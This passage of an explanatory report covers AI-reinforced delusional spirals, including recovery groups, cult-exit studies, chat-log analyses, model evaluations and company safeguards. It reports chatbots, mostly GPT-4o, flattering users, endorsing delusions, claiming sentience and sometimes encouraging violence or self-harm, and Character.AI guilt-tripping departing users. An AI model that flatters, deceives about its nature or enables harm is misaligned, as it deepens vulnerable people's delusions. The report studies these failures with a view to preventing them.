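The moderators say they have pulled several people out of spirals, mostly people who had already begun to doubt. Brisson compares leaving a spiral to leaving an abusive relationship, because people hate to admit that someone has manipulated them. Brooks finds spiritual delusions very hard to dispute. He also described people "so deep in it that they don't need ChatGPT anymore" because they see the delusion in everything. Supporters in the group use Amador's LEAP method.

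These are the impressions of people who run the group and badly want it to work. The group would also seem to succeed with doubters even if it had no effect, because someone who already doubts is probably coming out of the delusion anyway. If the video call screens out applicants who are still certain, moderators will see fewer of the people most likely to stay deluded.

No published study follows the group's members over time. The closest data are the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, but these don't show what the support group achieved. In the 84 accounts that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, and the middle half ranged from six weeks to nine months. Some of those people were still unwell when the account was written, so the median isn't a typical recovery time.

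The group could easily collect better evidence. Moderators already speak to every applicant, so they could ask how strongly applicants believe the chatbot's claims, how well they sleep and how many hours a day they spend with the chatbot. Asking again after three and six months would show who had improved, as long as the moderators also tracked down people who had stopped coming. The results would still lack a comparison group, but they would be much better evidence than anecdotes. Money may be the obstacle. Brisson has been funding the project with money from his earlier businesses and told The Hustle he could continue for about another year and a half.

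### Grief and shame after leaving a group

Some members of the support group liken coming out of a spiral to leaving a cult. Researchers have interviewed former members of high-control groups about life after leaving, in more depth than anyone has yet interviewed chatbot users. *Living Between Two Different Worlds* (Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen, 2021) draws on interviews with 18 people in Finland who had left Jehovah's Witnesses, Pentecostal congregations and other demanding religious communities. *Being in-between* (Hadding, Semb and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 former cult members in Sweden. *Grieving the Living* (Ransom, Monk and Heim, 2021) covers interviews with six former Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain whose families or friends were shunning them.

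The shunned Witnesses were grieving for people who were still alive. Two of them independently compared it to losing everyone they knew in a plane crash, except that those people were still living their lives. The Finnish interviewees also grieved for lost time. One kept asking why they had given away their "whole youth" and done as they were told. Shame made it hard to talk about the past. A Swedish interviewee claimed to have been at boarding school because that was easier than explaining the cult.

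Members also lost a way of judging themselves. Sue, one of the former Witnesses, had always judged how she was doing by the hours she spent preaching and how often she spoke at meetings. Without this "measuring stick," as she called it, she didn't know who she was.

Hadding and colleagues call the period after leaving an "in-between time," when the old view of the world has stopped working and nothing has replaced it. During this time, some people attempted suicide, harmed themselves or drank heavily. The Finnish interviewees described "floating in emptiness," meaning that they belonged to neither world. But deprogrammers used "floating" to mean slipping back into the cult's state of mind, and the Swedish interviews contain examples close to that. Whenever one former member said anything slightly negative about the group, they still felt they would die on the spot. Another stopped believing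 that everyone outside the group was evil only after a long period of isolation.

Former members can also want to go back because they miss people, whatever they now think of the doctrine. One of the Swedish interviewees missed the friends and the feeling of belonging, and felt "a certain desire to return." Loneliness and leftover belief probably need different responses, since information can weaken a belief but won't make someone less lonely.

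Life outside also brought relief and joy. Several Finnish interviewees described leaving as the most satisfying decision they had made. Björkmark and colleagues recruited mainly through an organization for people harmed by religion and looked for those who had struggled, so their interviews can't show how common the suffering is. Most of the defectors Stuart Wright interviewed in the 1980s simply felt wiser.

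### Therapy, and other people who have left

The Swedish interviewees had mixed experiences with health care. Clinicians tended to ignore religious and existential questions, and medication for depression and anxiety helped only partly. Those who received trauma-focused psychotherapy called it life-changing. One said that eye movement therapy, a trauma treatment, had saved their life and that support from other former members on Facebook and YouTube had been "at least as important."

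Many therapists may know little about abusive groups. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues surveyed 232 Italian psychologists for *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026). Nearly half had worked with someone involved in an abusive group, but formal training was limited, and many had learned about the subject mainly from nonacademic sources.

Trauma therapy may not suit most chatbot users. The Swedish interviewees had lived through events such as beatings, incest and being shunned by their families, and most had grown up in the group. Someone who spent two months on a false theory may be deeply ashamed without having such trauma. The complaint about existential questions seems more relevant. If a psychiatrist treats a man's mania but never asks what his mission meant to him, the man has to work that out alone or with the chatbot.

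The Swedish and British interviews both suggest that meeting others who have left helps, and Björkmark and colleagues found more generally that new relationships outside the old community helped. Claire, a former Witness first expelled at 15, found a Facebook group decades later and said she couldn't express how much it had helped. Sue left before such groups existed and remembered having nobody to talk to as one of the hardest parts. But most of the interviewees came through social media or support organizations, so people who tried such a group and disliked it would rarely turn up in these studies.

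### What a chatbot user loses

A chatbot user usually has more to go back to than a former cult member. No elders order his family to shun him, and he has typically been away for months, whereas the Swedish interviewees had spent an average of 16 years in their groups. Like someone who joined a cult as an adult, he also has an earlier life to resume. Björkmark and colleagues found that people who had joined as adults often still had friends and family outside who helped them after they left. In the British interviews, Jo had joined at 27 and left at 47. She felt her identity had survived because she was a senior nurse and felt valued at work.

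This comparison rests on few people, since at most 10 of the 35 interviewees across the three studies had joined as adults. Having an earlier life to return to also doesn't guarantee an easy exit. Sophie, who joined as an adult, said her self-esteem was never a problem, but she was hospitalized with psychosis after the Witnesses expelled her.

Tinelli and colleagues conclude from earlier research that involving the family helps prevent relapse. Ransom and colleagues point out that people recovering from addiction often have their families' support, while former Witnesses lose theirs. In this respect, chatbot users are more like people recovering from addiction. Their relatives may be exhausted or angry, and some will have left. Sometimes the user is the one who leaves, as Dex's wife did. But many relatives would welcome the user back.

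What a person loses when he gives up an AI-reinforced delusion may sound trivial to others. Brooks described going from a "world-saving genius" to someone who had been living in a delusion. One person Yang and colleagues interviewed called the chatbot a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen." A former cult member can keep some of what the group gave him. Several of the Swedish interviewees still valued having learned to talk to strangers and stand up for their beliefs. But a man who believed he had discovered a new physics has to give up both the discovery and the admiration, because they both came from the chatbot.

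He may also miss the chatbot as a companion. Brisson says it left his uncle with a lingering emptiness and perhaps a craving. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* ends with a user telling the chatbot that it may not have known it was lying, and that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight."

Chatbot users can also go back much more easily than former cult members can. When Claire wanted to rejoin the Witnesses as a teenager, she had to sit at the back of the hall while everybody ignored her. Sophie asked them five times to take her back, and they refused each time. A chatbot user can return in seconds, at any hour, and get a friendly reply, unless the company has withdrawn the model he was attached to. This may be why Brooks sees people relapse and come back within days.

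### What people say helped them quit

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Most fit one of three types. In 125, the person was absorbed in roleplay with fictional characters, and in 86 the chatbot had become a friend or partner. Only 13 involved compulsively asking it for information, the type that most resembles work on a grand theory. Of the 197 posts and comments that mentioned symptoms, 45 described relapse.

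Seventy-nine entries rated something the person had tried. The most common approaches were these:

| What people tried | Helpful | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or stopping, often by deleting the app or account | 13 | 15 |
| Substitute activities and hobbies | 18 | 1 |
| More time with people (companion users) | 4 | 0 |
| More time with people (roleplay users) | 0 | 3 |

Deleting an account is easy to undo. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop. The chatbot service Character.AI made leaving harder by warning users that they would lose "the love that we shared."

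The table's rows for hobbies and quitting measure different things, so the large gap in favor of hobbies is misleading. Quitting is the goal as well as a method, so anyone who relapses will say that it failed. A person who took up drawing and kept using the chatbot may not think to report that drawing didn't work. The results probably mean that deleting the app leaves empty hours, and people do better when they have a plan for filling them.

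The figures on human contact are very small, but they make sense. Old friends can replace a chatbot that someone used for company, as they did for one person who successfully quit, but a phone call can't replace the experience of living inside a story.

It is less clear what this means for delusions. Shen and colleagues studied compulsive use, and many of the people in their study knew their characters weren't real. Some researchers doubt that chatbot addiction is a disorder. The substitutes that worked were often close to the original habit, such as writing fan fiction or joining a roleplay server. For a person with a delusion, a close substitute could be a mistake, and art or the gym seems safer. A man who has just given up a theory of everything, for example, probably shouldn't replace ChatGPT with a forum where amateurs share such theories.

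### Stopping completely or using chatbots less

Brooks has largely stopped using AI, and so has Brisson, who never had a spiral himself, but Micky Small and some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed still use chatbots. Nobody appears to have compared how people do after stopping completely with how they do after cutting down.

The main advantage of stopping completely is simplicity. Using AI "only for work" requires a judgment each time, which is hard for a person who is slipping back. It also protects less than it seems to, because many spirals started with practical tasks. Ms. A, the patient in San Francisco, went back to long conversations with ChatGPT before her second episode, though they may not have caused it.

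But a total ban is hard to keep when an employer expects people to use AI tools, and someone who breaks it may hide the lapse. A ban also doesn't treat the illness. Taka, the neurologist in Japan, became more dangerous after he quit using AI.

It is probably best for the person to stop using chatbots completely while they still hold the belief or aren't sleeping, and for some time after that. Someone who has relapsed through ordinary use has good reason to stay off them longer. Others could try going back with limits that a relative or friend knows about. The psychiatrist John Torous told CBS News that bad outcomes have often followed conversations running to thousands of messages. He suggested that users reset the chatbot's memory to avoid becoming attached, and take a break if they start to think it is sentient. He was talking about prevention, but the same limits seem reasonable after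 a spiral, along with not using the chatbot at night or to discuss the old theory. The 19-year-old whose chatbot was named Noah agreed to a plan much like this with his treatment team.

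## What chatbots say to deluded users

Limits on chatbot use would matter less if chatbots responded well to deluded people. The fullest record of their responses is a set of chat logs, obtained by Stanford researchers, from 19 people who reported psychological harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes the 391,562 messages in those logs. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model until August 2025.

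The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. They couldn't check every message by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each one from 0 to 10 on each code. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. Human raters then checked 560 messages and found that Gemini reported too many matches. They confirmed 183 of the 299 it found in that sample.

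| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages (average across users) | Gemini's matches that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user's views | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

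The study found that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. That category includes restating what the user said, which Amador teaches relatives to do, so the figure overstates the flattery. The figure for claims of grand significance is also unreliable, since raters confirmed fewer than a third of the matches they checked. The findings on praise and claims of sentience are much more reliable. In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. But the study has no logs from untroubled users, who may also have received plenty of praise from GPT-4o.

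### Suicide, violence and longer conversations

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings 66% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time. About 10% of the time, it encouraged or enabled self-harm. After a violent message, it discouraged violence 17% of the time and encouraged it 33% of the time.

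These percentages describe very few people. Three participants had more than four suicidal messages each, and two had more than four violent ones. Gemini coded the chatbots' replies, and human raters confirmed just 3 of the 10 replies it had marked as encouraging violence and 3 of the 10 it had marked as discouraging it, so both violence percentages could be very inaccurate.

In the same study, after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Such messages from the chatbot may have kept people talking, but someone who is falling in love will probably keep talking anyway.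 The analysis also doesn't compare each user's conversations with one another, so a few devoted users could account for much of the pattern.

### How a chatbot's own words keep a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the same logs to estimate how each delusional message affects later ones. In its statistical model, a delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. The effects add up, so the likelihood grows if new delusional messages arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded.

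| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The strengths are on a logarithmic scale, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A user's delusional message has by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but only 5% of that effect remains two turns later, compared with 58% for the chatbot's own delusional messages. Chatbots also wrote delusional messages nearly twice as often as users did (29% versus 15%), so their effects had more chance to add up.

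This fits how chatbots work, because a language model processes the whole conversation again each time it replies, including its own earlier messages, and tends to continue in the same vein. But the statistics only show which messages follow which, so they can't establish causes. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on a theory of machine consciousness, their delusional messages will cluster regardless of who leads the conversation. Gemini also labeled each message with the three preceding messages as context, which could have made neighboring labels more alike.

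### What clearing the context could do

If a chatbot's earlier replies sustain a delusion, removing them from its context should help. *The Dynamics of Delusion* doesn't test this, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which GPT-5.4 received the same excerpts from real conversations with and without the preceding messages. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

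A shorter context probably makes replies somewhat safer, but it doesn't change what the user believes. In the statistical model, users' delusional messages affected their own later messages for almost as long as the chatbot's messages affected its own. Users can also restore context that the company has cleared. One participant in the chat-log study had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

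Clearing the context also removes warning signs. If a man tells a chatbot he hasn't slept for three nights, then asks it to draft his resignation letter in a new conversation, the chatbot no longer has access to what he said about his sleep.

### Why facts and warnings are not enough

Companies could also try to make chatbots strictly truthful, or warn users that chatbots flatter them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* tests both ideas in simulation. The simulated user starts undecided about a false claim. In each round he states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. He assumes that the chatbot chose at random, and adjusts his belief by exactly the amount that assumption justifies.

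Suppose the claim is that his new theory of physics works. It doesn't, so each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of counting against it and a 40% chance of seeming to support it. An impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence 40% of the time, and he would gradually learn the truth. But when he says that the theory works, a flattering chatbot can report supporting evidence without lying whenever at least one of the two pieces seems to support it. The chance of that is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%.

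Because he thinks the evidence is a random sample, each supporting piece multiplies his odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each opposing piece divides them by 1.5. If he starts from even odds, a lead of three supporting pieces brings him to 77% confidence, and a lead of twelve brings him past 99%, the study's threshold for a catastrophic spiral. The surer he gets, the more often he says the theory works, and the more supporting evidence the chatbot gives him. If he had happened to voice doubts early on, the same chatbot would have picked evidence against the theory and led him toward the truth.

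When the simulated chatbot could also invent evidence and flattered the user in every reply, half of the users spiraled. Restricting it to facts lowered the rate, but the rate stayed above that of an impartial chatbot. Warned users also did better, because they could notice that the chatbot kept agreeing and discount what it told them. A chatbot that flattered moderately was the most dangerous to them, because they still had some reason to trust it. Even with both protections, a chatbot that flattered in 20% or more of its replies caused more spirals than an impartial one. Brooks also kept going after he came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him.

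This is consistent with the experiments in which chatbots used facts to weaken conspiracy beliefs. Those chatbots had instructions to argue against the theory, while this one picks facts the user will like. The simulated user also has no other source of information. A second source that didn't flatter him would probably help a lot, though the study didn't simulate one.

### How newer models respond

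*DelusionEval*'s main test uses 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from 18 of the Stanford participants. After each user message, a newer model wrote its own reply, and GPT-5.1 judged it. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Encouraged or enabled violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 1% | 70% |
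| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 5% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 15% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 37% | 45% | 9% | 30% |
| Original replies (mostly GPT-4o) | 85% | 81% | 15% | 28% |

The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown the behavior in question, so these rates describe hard cases rather than everyday use. This also explains much of why GPT-4o looked better the second time, since a model will usually improve when it is rerun on excerpts where it did badly. Newer models get the same advantage over the original replies, so it is fairer to compare them with GPT-4o's second attempt. In that comparison, Grok 4.20 was worse at everything except discouraging self-harm.

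A chatbot can also avoid endorsing delusions and still fail to help. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, endorsed delusions in only 9% of replies but discouraged self-harm in just 6%. The visible reasoning of a larger Qwen model often justified harmful replies as fiction or roleplay.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test what difference the delusion itself makes. They ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models and scored safety with measures from *The Psychogenic Machine*. Each of 30 invented characters had two versions, one with a delusion and one without. In both, the character grew more distressed and finally talked about self-harm or hurting someone. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%.

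OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, suggested outside help in 66% of conversations at the most dangerous stage when the character had no delusion, but in only 22% when he had one. The weaker models recognized the character's distress in both versions but were less likely to act on it when he expressed it through a delusion. When the researchers told them to assess the distress before replying, they rated it about equally high in both.

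Telling these models to assess distress first therefore did little for deluded characters. The models confirmed fewer delusions when they first judged whether the user was deluded and then wrote themselves advice on how to reply. But OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, so this remedy is least reliable where it is most needed. *Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adjusting replies to a running score of the user's delusional language. Having a model summarize the conversation before replying made it less likely to suggest help, so summaries may not preserve the useful parts of a long context.

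In the two tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in under 5% of turns with simulated users but endorsed them in 12% of its replies to the real excerpts. The tests use different scales and judges, but the gap could also plausibly come from Haiku staying consistent with earlier replies in the conversation. With simulated users, those replies were its own and mostly sound, while in the real excerpts they came from a chatbot that had been agreeing with the user for pages.

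Luke Nicholls and colleagues studied the effect of conversation history more directly in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. According to Moore and colleagues, Nicholls's team gave models the history of a single simulated conversation and coded 200 test items by hand. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits the study with showing that accumulated context brings out differences between models, but criticizes it for testing only five models, using a script that adapted to the replies, and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The last omission is serious because so many of the reported delusions concern a conscious AI.

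### The app and the version that programmers use

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, because automating the app is difficult. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether this choice affects the results. They ran 14 opening prompts through GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in both the ChatGPT app and the API, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns. Another AI played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into the app by hand. The assistants also graded every reply from both the app and the API.

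GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior in the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than in the API. In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply. The two suggested outside help about equally often in the app, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. Someone whose beliefs are escalating probably needs the suggestion more at the end.

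The graders agreed only moderately, and 14 conversations per version is a small sample. The most awkward finding for other researchers is that results changed over time under the same model name. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior on these prompts, and in October it showed roughly the reverse. The newest models in any of these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, and companies have released others since.

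### Mixed messages and sudden changes of tone

A single reply can be both helpful and harmful. One user in the Stanford logs believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and said that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should "do it with her beside you." The reply encouraged him to delay the violence, but it also endorsed the violence and his belief that she could come back. ChatGPT gave Ms. A a milder mix of warning and encouragement about her dead brother.

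The person can accept only the half he wants. Sympathetic replies often have the same problem. When the four weaker models in *Lost in Delusion* validated a deluded character's feelings, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. Clinicians aim to acknowledge someone's distress without agreeing with the belief behind it, which Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. GPT-5.5 did this best. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe but more dismissive, scoring 0.71 for dismissiveness on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5, although human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive.

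A chatbot can also agree with a user for weeks and then turn cold, perhaps because the company has updated it. No published study appears to have tested how deluded users react to this, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* leaves the effects of refusals and corrections to future research. But participants in the Stanford study often feared that someone would erase a chatbot they believed was conscious, and this fear seemed to feed delusions about AI developers. To a user with this fear, a suddenly formal reply could look like evidence that the company had silenced the chatbot.

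The change may not last, either. Micky Small's chatbot apologized to her and soon became Solara again. A chatbot can express doubt more easily early on. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested help to 67% of the deluded characters as soon as they became mildly distressed, so it had little agreement to take back.

### A question at 3 a.m.

Suppose a man has spent 18 days developing a theory of gravity with a chatbot that keeps calling it historic. At 3 a.m., he asks whether he should quit his job to work on it full time. He hasn't mentioned suicide or violence. If he had, getting him urgent help would come first.

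The chatbot could keep agreeing and tell the user to follow his calling. Its earlier messages make this reply the most likely one, and he could resign within hours.

The chatbot could tell him flatly that the theory is wrong and he should keep his job. That may be true, but after 18 days of praise from the same chatbot, he has no reason to think the correction is more honest than the praise. A bare denial may also provoke reactance.

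The chatbot could decline to discuss the matter and give him a crisis line number. This reply wouldn't answer his question about his job or address his theory, though tests that count referrals would score it as a success. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* also raises doubts about relying on crisis line numbers, because many of its participants were in crisis repeatedly.

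A better reply might read: "I hope you won't resign tonight. I've called this theory historic many times without good reason. When I check it now, the third step doesn't follow from the second. You've put a lot of work into it, so I'd like it to be checked properly. Could you send that step to a physicist who hasn't read our chats? It's 3 a.m., and you said you were up last night too. I hope you can get some sleep, and talk to your brother Tom before you decide anything about the job."

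He can do most of this without giving up the theory, much as a patient in LEAP can agree to sleep without agreeing that he is ill. Nobody has tested the whole reply on people with delusions, and some parts have better evidence than others.

| Part of the reply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Stops agreeing but respects his effort | GPT-5.5 can do something similar with simulated users. The effect on deluded people is unknown. |
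| Points to a specific error | Facts weakened conspiracy beliefs in experiments. Untested on delusions. |
| Admits that the earlier praise was unfounded | Untested. Brooks's spiral ended after an admission, but Small's first one changed little. |
| Proposes an outside check | Therapists test beliefs with patients over months. Untested when a chatbot suggests it. |
| Suggests sleep | The Feeling Safe program treated poor sleep, among other problems. Untested when a chatbot suggests it. |
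| Names a person to talk to | Untested |
| Asks him to put off the decision | Untested |

It would be unethical to have a chatbot keep agreeing with some deluded users just to create a comparison group. Comparing two careful replies, one with the admission and one without, would be easier to justify.

The admission is the riskiest part. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after ChatGPT made such an admission to him. So the chatbot should ask the man how he is taking it, and ask directly about suicide if he sounds hopeless. Without the admission, though, he would get advice that contradicts 18 days of praise with no explanation. While that praise remains in the context, the chatbot may return to it in its next reply. Starting a new conversation that keeps the admission and drops the praise might prevent this, but it is also untested.

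The chatbot also has to choose the person carefully. Tom is a good choice if the man has spoken of him warmly, but a bad one if the man thinks Tom is spying on him. If he hasn't mentioned anyone, the chatbot can ask whom he would trust to tell him he was wrong.

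## What AI companies can do beyond the chatbot's reply

A company can do more for the man with the theory of gravity than improve the chatbot's replies. It can interrupt the session, switch him to a different model, ask a trained person to read the conversation, contact his brother or close his account. It also has information his family may lack, such as how many nights he has spent talking to the chatbot. But its staff have never met him, and they would have to find him among hundreds of millions of users who are not deluded.

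OpenAI is the most useful company to study here because it has estimated how many of its users are in trouble and has withdrawn a model that many people were attached to.

### What OpenAI measured and changed

When the delusional spirals of 2025 began, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Their article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. An early warning came in March, when users emailed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders to say that ChatGPT was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe.

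That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. The company had retrained its default model, GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It had also added reminders to take breaks, expanded access to crisis lines and begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It reported these results:

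| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

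The published 0.07% figure covers possible emergencies, so it is not an estimate of AI-reinforced delusions. OpenAI's guidelines treat an isolated delusion as a less severe sign, so the figure might leave out someone whose only symptom is a false theory. It would also include someone who became manic for reasons unrelated to AI.

The gains are probably real but hard to measure. OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to define a good reply on the automated test, so a large improvement on that test is unsurprising. The comparison by clinicians is more convincing, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In a separate comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. None of these tests measured whether users got better.

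Most of the safeguards OpenAI has described since then concern suicide and violence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries," short notes about earlier warning signs that the chatbot can draw on in a later conversation. In the company's tests spanning several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many replies were still unsafe.

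These notes could preserve warning signs that would otherwise be lost when a chatbot's context is cleared. But they cover only self-harm and harm to others, so there might be no note about someone who hasn't slept for three nights and believes they're on a mission to save the world. OpenAI's alerts to relatives have the same gap. If Allan Brooks began his delusional spiral today, he would probably get better replies, but nothing OpenAI has described would lead it to tell anyone he knew.

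Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a small model that checks conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner with helplines. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app focus on what the chatbot should not produce, including instructions for suicide. None of these documents describes a way to tell a relative that an adult user may be deluded.

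### Finding one user in 1,400

Suppose a company builds a detector that catches 95% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are assumptions, and generous ones for a judgment on which trained raters often disagree. In one week, the detector would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
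|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 532,000 | 28,000 | 560,000 |
| Users without signs | 7,994,400 | 791,445,600 | 799,440,000 |
| All users | 8,526,400 | 791,473,600 | 800,000,000 |

Only about 6% of the 8.5 million flagged users would be true cases. The detector would rarely flag a healthy user, but there are so many healthy users that false flags would outnumber correct ones by 15 to 1. Even if the detector caught every true case, the 6% would rise only to 6.5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one in 1,500 healthy users.

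OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. A company can demand stronger evidence before flagging someone, but then it misses more people who need help. It can also run a second check on everyone the first one flags. This works well if the two checks make different mistakes, but they may not. Both could wrongly flag a novelist writing about a prophet, or a mathematician who really has found something with a chatbot's help, and could do so repeatedly.

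Companies could avoid part of this problem by checking the chatbot's messages instead of diagnosing the user. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A chatbot that has told a man 50 times that he isn't delusional needs correcting whether or not he is ill. If the tool flags a message by mistake, the user just gets a less flattering reply.

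### Breaks, memory and a change of model

The mildest step a company can take is to remind users to take a break, which OpenAI already does in long sessions. The idea came partly from its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or unwell people use chatbots more. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the MIT Media Lab's repost of the same investigation, reports that safety researchers suggested break reminders, but the idea lapsed for months. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed.

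A company can safely show a pop-up reminder to 8 million people who don't need it, but it may not do much for those who do. A man who has gone without sleep for his mission can dismiss it in a second. The company could go further and pause long conversations overnight, but that would also cut off a night-shift nurse or a frightened person with no one else awake to talk to. Nobody appears to have tested either measure on deluded users.

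Clearing the chatbot's memory goes further. Users can do it themselves, as the 19-year-old with the chatbot named Noah did under his treatment plan, but no company appears to do it when a user seems deluded. The tests with long and short excerpts suggest it would make replies somewhat safer. But clearing the memory without warning would erase months of useful background for a novelist whom the detector had flagged by mistake, and a user who believes the chatbot is conscious might experience it as a killing. A gentler option is to stop the model from drawing on old conversations while still letting the user read them. The company could ask first, and undo the change if the user objected.

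OpenAI switches some users to a different model without asking. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes the company's September 2025 announcement that it would do this for some sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. The switch can happen in the middle of a chat. Since newer models endorse delusions much less often than GPT-4o did, a person with delusions probably gets a safer reply. A healthy user flagged by mistake gets a reply in a different tone, which is tolerable.

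A sudden change in the chatbot's voice could still go badly for someone who thinks it is a captive mind. He knows how it usually sounds, and may take a change mid-sentence as proof that the company is interfering. A short notice explaining the change wouldn't remove that suspicion, but hiding the change would justify it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) also cites research in which abrupt refusals by chatbots distressed the people they were meant to protect.

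### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally ran the nearest thing to a large test of sudden separation on August 7, 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

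OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o lasted. The company announced on January 29 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). If the figure refers to all 800 million weekly users, it means about 800,000 people. They were probably among those most attached to it, because everyone else had moved on to other models.

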